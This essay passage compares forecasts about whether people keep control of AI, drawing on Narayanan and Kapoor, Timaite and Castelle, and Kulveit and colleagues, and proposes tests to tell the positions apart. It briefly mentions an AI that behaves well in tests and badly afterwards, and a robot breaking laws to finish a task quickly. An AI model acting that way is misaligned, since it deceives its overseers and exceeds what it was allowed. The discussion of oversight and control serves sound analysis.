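Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. AI gains power when people deploy it, and organisations deploy new technology slowly, so people have many chances to decide what an AI system may do.

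They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Factory work has already gone through a similar change, from making things by hand to monitoring and programming machines. They also quote Karen Levy's description of truck drivers, who inspect the vehicle, secure the load, talk to customers and do paperwork. Software that can drive on a motorway takes over only part of that job.

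Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when necessary, and automatic cut-offs to having a person approve every action. They expect such a person either to approve actions without scrutiny or to lose business to a less careful competitor. They also recommend giving each system access only to what its task requires. This directly addresses the problem of general tools, since an agent without access to a bank account is much less able to empty it. However, the restriction makes agents less useful to the many customers who want one precisely so that it can use all their accounts.

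They also reply to stories like Omohundro's that if a robot broke traffic laws because somebody had told it to fetch paper clips quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They accept that an AI might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, but regard this as an engineering problem. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is, which is different from having shown that the risk is small.

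Some of their expectations have held up better than others. They thought AI could far outperform people at relatively few real tasks, and the gap between Microsoft's diagnostic system and generalist physicians is at least one result that fits poorly with that view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in their newsletter in September 2025, said the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. Anthropic's 2026 figures make this look doubtful. But they do not consider self-improvement the central question, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside its technical design and a better design cannot remove them. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025.

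In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not a continuation of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a serious gap in any reply to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument relies heavily on soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

### Agency as something people grant

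Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that it makes no sense to say AI models are gaining agency, because agency is not a property of a single machine. People grant agency to something when they treat it as able to answer for what it does. Some people may treat a chatbot this way while others don't, and a change in the law can alter its status without any change to the software.

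Timaite and Castelle take their definition of agency from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide it into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent and regard it as having rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle compared this definition with six that AI researchers published in the 1990s. All six included control over behaviour, but only one included any form of accountability, which was an expectation that an agent would return favours.

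Timaite and Castelle predict a struggle over blame when AI agents fail. They warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by attributing a harmful action to its AI agent. Their warning resembles Johnson and Verdicchio's reply to Matthias. But Johnson and Verdicchio hold that the people who release a machine are already responsible for it, while Timaite and Castelle think that societies have to settle who is accountable through custom and law. They point to California, which has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars.

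Timaite and Castelle also predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". They had accountability in mind, and suggest asking users whether they would blame an agent for a mistake, or give it a present and expect one in return. If the phrase instead means useful work, Anthropic's coding figures show that agents arrived very soon afterwards, but many people who rely on a coding agent every day would still find the question about presents absurd.

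Their account is of limited help in judging danger. Nobody holds a flood accountable, but it can still destroy a town. A program could do serious harm that people could not stop, even if nobody regarded it as an agent.

### What would tell the positions apart

Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual change, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, so the speed of change will do little to show which view is right. A few years of rising wages may not distinguish the two views either, because Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

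| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions serve people less well as they need them less, and strict oversight becomes a competitive disadvantage | People keep their political influence and living standards where AI does most of the work |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | More jobs consist of directing and checking AI, and poorly controlled AI does badly in the market | Companies that give up human control keep winning business, or AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting elections |
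| Timaite and Castelle | People dispute who answers for AI's failures, and AI counts as an agent only where custom or law makes it accountable | People agree on which machines are agents from their abilities alone, whoever is accountable |

The sharpest disagreement is about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless companies to fail, and give self-driving cars as an example. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving division. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop using the state's freeways, which also shows that a government can still overrule the industry's most successful company.

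But a car crash is easy to see and fairly easy to connect to a manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media turned out differently, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. So each side may be right about different industries. An AI system that gives thousands of companies slightly bad advice would be more like social media than a car, and its makers would be under less pressure to control it.

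Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the amount of money it spends without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. These would be useful to know, but a high share of AI decisions would not prove that people had lost control. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that an individual who defers to a model is not necessarily harmed. Whether deferring disempowers them depends partly on whether it distorts their view of reality or leads them to judgements that are not really their own.

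Measuring whether people can still change the outcome would be more informative. A company could take a random sample of decisions made by its AI agents, ask its staff to reverse them, and record how many they reversed within a week and at what cost. If it repeated the exercise every year, rising costs would support Kulveit and colleagues, even if a manager still signed every decision, while stable costs would support Narayanan and Kapoor, even if AI made nearly all the decisions.

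Testing Timaite and Castelle's prediction requires evidence from courts, insurers and contracts. Agency washing will have worked if companies regularly avoid paying for an agent's expensive mistakes by persuading courts that it acted on its own. If courts keep making the company pay, however little anyone at the company knew about what the agent was doing, they will be applying Johnson and Verdicchio's rule.
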